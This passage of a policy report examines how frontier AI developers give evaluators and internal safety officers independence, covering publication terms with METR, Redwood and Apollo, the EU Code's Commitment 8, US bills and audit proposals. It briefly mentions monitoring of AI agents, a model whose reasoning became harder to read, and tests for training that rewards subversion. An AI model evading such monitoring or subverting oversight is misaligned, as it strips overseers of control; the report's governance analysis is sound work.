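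Three weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

AI developers have reason to fear leaks, since an evaluator who sees how a company trains its models learns things that a competitor would pay for. But a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. The technique that reportedly made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful also made its reasoning harder to read, and an evaluator could hardly explain that danger without revealing part of the technique.

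Anthropic told Reuters that seeking significant control did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said returning evaluators control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but with new firms it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. Faculty is presumably one of those new firms. If so, Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator and can also approve what it publishes, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise of no editorial control.

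OpenAI said it does not ask to approve the full text of a report. It removes confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

Evaluators did not always have that right. In a trial from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

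Apollo obtained better terms in November. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens the case for its conclusions. Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. If an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, for instance from the logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

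Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that saw them could train a model to answer them. Keeping the questions private may be difficult for evaluators who have to work on the developer's own devices, as METR and Redwood did in the summer.

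In their public letter, the evaluators ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers had signed it by October. But even evaluators who control their own text may soften it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's redactions had otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that, in some judgment calls, they had considered the risk that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. OpenAI could therefore influence the report without demanding changes.

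### Compared with resident inspectors

| | Resident inspector | Faculty at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Accenture | Apollo |
| Funding | Fees that plant owners must pay | Anthropic pays directly | OpenAI supplies computing power; any other payment is unclear |
| Access | A legal right, equal to a regular employee's | Promised as comparable to an employee's; details unsettled in September | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects |
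| Rotation | Normally leaves a plant after ten years (seven until September 2025) | None announced | The pilot lasts four months |
| Conflicts of interest | May not own shares in plant owners | Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic | Has assessed OpenAI's models before |
| Enforcement behind a finding | The plant's licence, fines and shutdown orders | None announced | None announced beyond publication |

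Rotation protects a resident inspector from growing too close to the plant's staff over many years. Apollo's team has almost the opposite problem, because four months is a short time to learn how a large developer trains its models. The team will also need OpenAI's goodwill if it wants to stay longer, whereas a resident inspector doesn't need the plant's consent to return the next year.

The arrangements at AI developers also cover individuals' finances less fully. The researchers' letter deals with evaluators as organisations, whereas the ethics rules for nuclear inspectors also cover each inspector's shares and job negotiations. A similar rule would be useful for AI evaluators, because one who owned shares in a developer could lose money by reporting a danger.

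Enforcement is the largest difference. Regulators can enforce a nuclear inspector's findings through the plant's licence, but OpenAI has not committed to any particular response if Apollo finds that training rewarded subversion. A developer could, for example, agree beforehand to stop using a model internally until the assessor accepts that the problem is fixed.

### What an evaluator could do for a safety approver

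An embedded evaluator could still help an approver who works for the developer. The head of model safety described earlier got enough processors for only two per cent of the test she wanted to run. An evaluator following the test could have reported how little of it her team had finished. The head of research would then have had to explain the shortage to people who did not depend on him for processors.

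An evaluator can also contribute expertise the approver lacks. An approver who finds something in a training log as puzzling as the rust at Davis-Besse could show it to an evaluator who has studied several developers' models. If the evaluator shares her concern, the chief executive will find it harder to dismiss her objection as one employee's excessive caution.

But an evaluator's report can be used against the approver. Apollo might find no sign of subversion in a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, a risk its four claims don't cover. A chief executive who wanted to launch could cite Apollo's favourable report, and the approver would have to explain why it didn't address her objection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety processes and governance but do not replace them.

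An evaluator also can't protect the approver's job or withhold approval in her place. The approver may not be free to confide in an evaluator, since California's SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to private evaluators.

An evaluator has reason to be cautious as long as the developer can end the arrangement. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". OpenAI probably wouldn't expel METR or Apollo after a critical report, because doing so would embarrass the company. It could more easily let a four-month agreement expire and offer narrower terms for the next one.

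The pooled funding that Anthropic favours would protect an evaluator's income but not her access. A developer could protect both by agreeing to a term of several years that executives could end early only with the consent of a board committee. If the evaluator had to leave, the contract could also let her publish a final report that includes what she was not allowed to examine.

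## Laws and proposals for independent safety officers at AI developers

An AI developer can protect its safety approver through her contract or its own policies, but it can often remove those protections just as easily. An external rule is harder to remove. The most detailed one on this subject is probably in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to do so. The systemic risks it lists include major accidents, loss of control over a model, and help with making biological weapons, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed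 that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk rules.

### The four responsibilities in Commitment 8

Commitment 8 of the safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a company that signs the Code to assign four responsibilities:

- Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks.
- Ownership means managing those risks and the response to serious incidents.
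- Support and monitoring means helping with the company's risk management and checking how well it works.
- Assurance means telling the directors, or another independent body, whether the company's risk management is adequate.

The company must describe this allocation in its safety framework and submit the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

Commitment 8 also describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be adequate. A committee of directors or an independent council oversees the risks, and the executives who run research or product development are responsible for managing them. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the risks. That executive must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that could create them. A head of internal audit or someone in a similar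 role provides assurance about how the risks are managed. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

The ban on combining monitoring with research is therefore weaker than it appears. A company that lets its head of research monitor his own models loses the presumption, but it can still argue that it meets the basic requirement, which is only to define everyone's responsibilities clearly. The presumption also applies only "as appropriate" for the company's risks.

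Anthropic has signed the Code. If Jared Kaplan is still both its chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer, he could not be the monitoring executive under this arrangement. Anthropic could treat him as an owner of the risks and assign the monitoring to a colleague, but Commitment 8 would not require it to give that colleague power to approve or block launches.

The wording was unclear enough that the European Commission published a legal analysis of it on 28 October 2026. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on the four responsibilities, which it found most in need of clarification, and gives companies a detailed checklist for assigning them.

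### Removal, pay and computing power

Commitment 8 does not require the board to approve the monitoring executive's removal or pay. It also doesn't give her a reporting line to the directors, although it gives one to whoever provides assurance. A chief executive could appoint her, set her bonus and dismiss her without breaching any of the commitment's specific terms. The drafters could have copied EU banking law, which already forbids a bank to remove its head of risk without the directors' prior approval.

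Commitment 8 requires signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture" and mentions pay and independence only as possible signs of one. The Code lists seven such signs, including incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, enough independence for safety staff to assess risks without bias, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. The list ends in "and/or", so a company can have a healthy culture without showing every sign.

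Another of the seven examples is not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. This would not cover an executive who only tells her colleagues that a launch should wait. The EU's separate whistleblower directive still applies, but the chairs who led the drafting considered existing legal protections limited. They urged the AI Office to open its own channel where employees could report anonymously.

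The Code sets stricter independence requirements for external assessors than for the monitoring executive. It defines an independent external assessor as someone who does not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and who reaches conclusions free from its control. It has no equivalent definition for the monitoring executive. An employee could not meet the same test, but the Code could have required the board's consent before dismissing the executive.

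The requirement on resources is more useful to her. A signatory's management bodies must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power, and the amounts must be appropriate for the risks. The head of model safety in the earlier example, who got enough processors for only two per cent of her test, would have a good argument that her company had broken this promise. She might still have trouble finding someone to hear it, because the Code's definition of a management body includes executives as well as the directors who supervise them. The executives who wanted the launch might therefore be the ones overseeing her resources.

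### Who signed, and how the EU enforces the Code

About 26 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Kroet (2025). Meta refused, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere as signatories, and lists xAI as having signed only the safety chapter.

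Four months after OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Code, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave neither company credit for a dedicated executive risk officer. The companies may have described one to the AI Office in private, since the Code lets signatories publish only a summary of their frameworks. The Commission could not yet enforce these duties.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can withdraw its signature from the Code at any time, but the AI Act still applies to it. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. Other companies must show that they comply with the Act in another way, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's, and should expect more requests for information and model access. Following the Code makes compliance easier to demonstrate but does not prove it. *Mapping General-Purpose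 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* explains that the Act reserves a formal presumption of conformity for official technical standards.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrections. It can also restrict a model's market access and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

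The AI Office sent its first formal requests later that month, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the safety requests covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The article doesn't mention questions about who is responsible for risk inside the companies. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and how they had changed their practices in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

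If a signatory dismissed its monitoring executive a week after she objected to a launch, the AI Office could ask who now does her job and request the company's records of key risk decisions, which signatories must keep. If the records showed that the company had denied her the processors for an important test, the Office could pursue it over inadequate resources. But Commitment 8 provides no way to reinstate her, and the company could replace her with someone less likely to object.

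### American bills and the White House accord

In the United States, lawmakers have concentrated on audits and public disclosure. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with Democratic support. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would replace differing state rules with national standards and impose heavier duties on larger developers, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. None of the duties Ripon Advance lists protects a developer's own safety officer.

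CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a senior OpenAI executive had endorsed the audit requirement. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats will then control both chambers, having won the midterm elections partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to Uuk.

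New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, required large developers to designate senior staff responsible for complying with their safety protocols, but it gave those staff no special protection from dismissal. Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with outside reviewers. SB 813 would have let private bodies certify developers' safety practices and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but it doesn't require a board to approve anyone's dismissal.

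The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, comes closest to the bank rules in what it covers. According to the Associated Press, it includes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A safety officer could complain to the committee instead of the chief executive, and the auditor might notice if the company ignored the officer. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that signed it and then dismissed its officer or dissolved the committee would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

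### Protections modelled on independent agencies

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (October 2024), the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo proposed protections aimed directly at safety staff. He modeled them on American agencies that Congress had partly insulated from the president. For example, the Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. The Federal Reserve also funds itself with interest on government securities, so it does not need a budget from Congress.

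Caputo applied this to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the staff who review evidence of dangerous capabilities. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. They rotated every year and had no protection from removal. If they decided a risk was not serious, they could recommend doing nothing. The directors were supposed to check the chief executive, but they relied for information on a group he had chosen.

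He proposed that the board ratify appointments instead of only being consulted, and that the company protect members from removal and set aside money for their work that did not depend on its growth. Together, these changes would stop the chief executive from filling the group with allies or threatening its members' livelihoods. The separate fund would also partly solve the problem of equity, because staff paid from it would have less reason to care about the share price.

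Caputo's other example, the Federal Trade Commission, has since become a weaker legal model, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could remove its commissioners without cause. That ruling rests on the president's constitutional powers, which a chief executive doesn't have, so a company's directors can still agree to limit how the chief executive dismisses a safety officer. Caputo also argues that the case for insulating safety staff is stronger inside a company than in government, because the executive in government is at least supposed to serve the public, whereas a developer's pursuit of profit can conflict with the public good.

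A removal clause has to define "cause" to include misconduct but exclude a disagreement over a launch, or the protection will mean little. A fixed fund would also buy a shrinking share of the company's computing power as the company grew, as happened with OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team. The fund would have to grow with the company's training runs, or the company would have to guarantee processors separately.

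### Building an internal audit function

Jonas Schuett's proposal would protect internal auditors instead. He argues that frontier developers need auditors who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board. They could find weaknesses in the company's risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the dangers, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Because they would not approve launches themselves, they could check the work of whoever does.

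*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out practical choices for companies, starting with what to audit. Auditors could examine the models, for instance by checking whether tests for dangerous capabilities are valid. They could also examine the systems around the models, such as access controls and incident response, and the company's governance, including safety committees, the approvals needed for a release, and the ways executives can override them.

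The last of these matters most to an officer who approves launches. An auditor could find that the chief executive had overruled her without telling the board, or that she had approved every launch within an hour of receiving the evidence.

A developer must also choose who does the auditing. Its own employees would know the company well but depend on it for their careers. An outside firm would be less dependent because it has other clients, but it would also know less about the company. The paper also considers a mixed arrangement in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists. This looks like the best choice for a developer whose auditors lack technical expertise, provided that the board, rather than the chief executive, hires and dismisses the head of audit.

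The third choice is how often to audit. An annual audit may suit a business that changes slowly, but an AI developer could launch several models between two audits. Anthropic already writes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its auditors could check each report before the decision that depends on it, but they would have less time to investigate thoroughly.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests a structure in which the head of research reports to the chief executive, the chief risk officer to the board or its risk committee, and the head of audit to the board or its audit committee. This would give the risk officer the direct line to the directors that Commitment 8 leaves out.

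### Slower launches and distance from engineers

Caputo concedes that independent safety staff would slow a company down. Executives would meet resistance, and money spent on safety could not go towards products that help people. He accepts these drawbacks as part of regulation. A developer in a race will find this less convincing if its competitors don't face the same drawbacks, which was Anthropic's argument in February 2026 for dropping its commitment to pause. A law that covered every frontier developer would address this problem better than a voluntary promise.

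Much of the delay also comes from how well a company equips its safety staff. The test in the earlier example needed 500 processors for ten days. With 50 processors it would take 100 days. A developer that reserved the processors when it scheduled the training run could let the approver run her full test and still know the launch date well in advance. Protection from dismissal adds delay only if the officer objects to something, and that delay may be worthwhile.

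Signatories to the Code must normally give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they launch it. They can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if they provide an interim one and the Office believes they are acting in good faith. This helps companies meet their launch dates, but the Office may receive the complete evidence after the public has the model.

Separating safety staff from research could also leave them ignorant of what the engineers are doing. Credit Suisse's independent risk staff had to ask the business side for basic information about Archegos, and a safety officer outside the research division might similarly have to ask for test logs.

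Caputo's changes concern who appoints, pays and removes the safety staff, but the staff could still work beside the engineers. The Code separates the monitoring executive from responsibility for research, but it also entitles her to information and knowledge. Direct access to training records would protect her better, because engineers who see her as an obstacle may be slow to answer her questions. Some loss of contact is probably unavoidable, since people speak less freely to someone who can delay their work.

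### False assurance

An officer with an impressive title can reassure directors and the public without making the company safer. Traders may have policed themselves less after their banks appointed a chief risk officer, and engineers could likewise leave safety to the approving officer.

Audits have a similar weakness because much depends on judgments that an auditor may not question. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that developers decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Nobody requires them to disclose that these are their own decisions. If a developer's procedure calls for three days of testing and the danger would appear only on the fifth day, an auditor can truthfully report that the developer followed its procedure. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that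 would make such choices visible without dictating them.

Records made at the time of each decision would also help. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. These records matter especially for a safety officer who approves launches. If the company writes down her objection and its answer before the launch, an auditor can later judge both against what people knew then. If it reconstructs the discussion after an accident, everyone involved has a reason to remember it differently. The Code requires signatories to keep track of key decisions but lets them compile the information when the AI Office asks, so a company that wanted a reliable record would have to do more than the Code requires.

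### Protections without a regulator

The hardest objection to both proposals is that a company can abandon its own rules when they become expensive. Caputo cites the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, who doubts that unusual corporate structures can restrain the profit motive and argues that a safety team will not survive unless the company's basic structure includes a counterweight to the chief executive. Caputo partly agrees. He notes that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left after the board that had dismissed Sam Altman was replaced, and he thinks outside regulation would be necessary even if developers adopted everything he proposes.

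Internal protections would still be useful in the meantime. The Federal Reserve knew about many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses and acted too slowly, so a regulator is no guarantee either. An officer with a secure post can also help the regulator by telling it which tests the company skipped, which it may never know to ask about if it relies on the company's written account.

The EU's regulator relies heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk reports that in November 2026 a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. When the Code came out, the chairs of its safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and to recruit technical experts much faster.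 Hungary has since proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena.

The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years. It could use a review to propose that directors approve the monitoring executive's removal and pay, as they already do at banks. Existing signatories would then have to decide whether to sign the new version.
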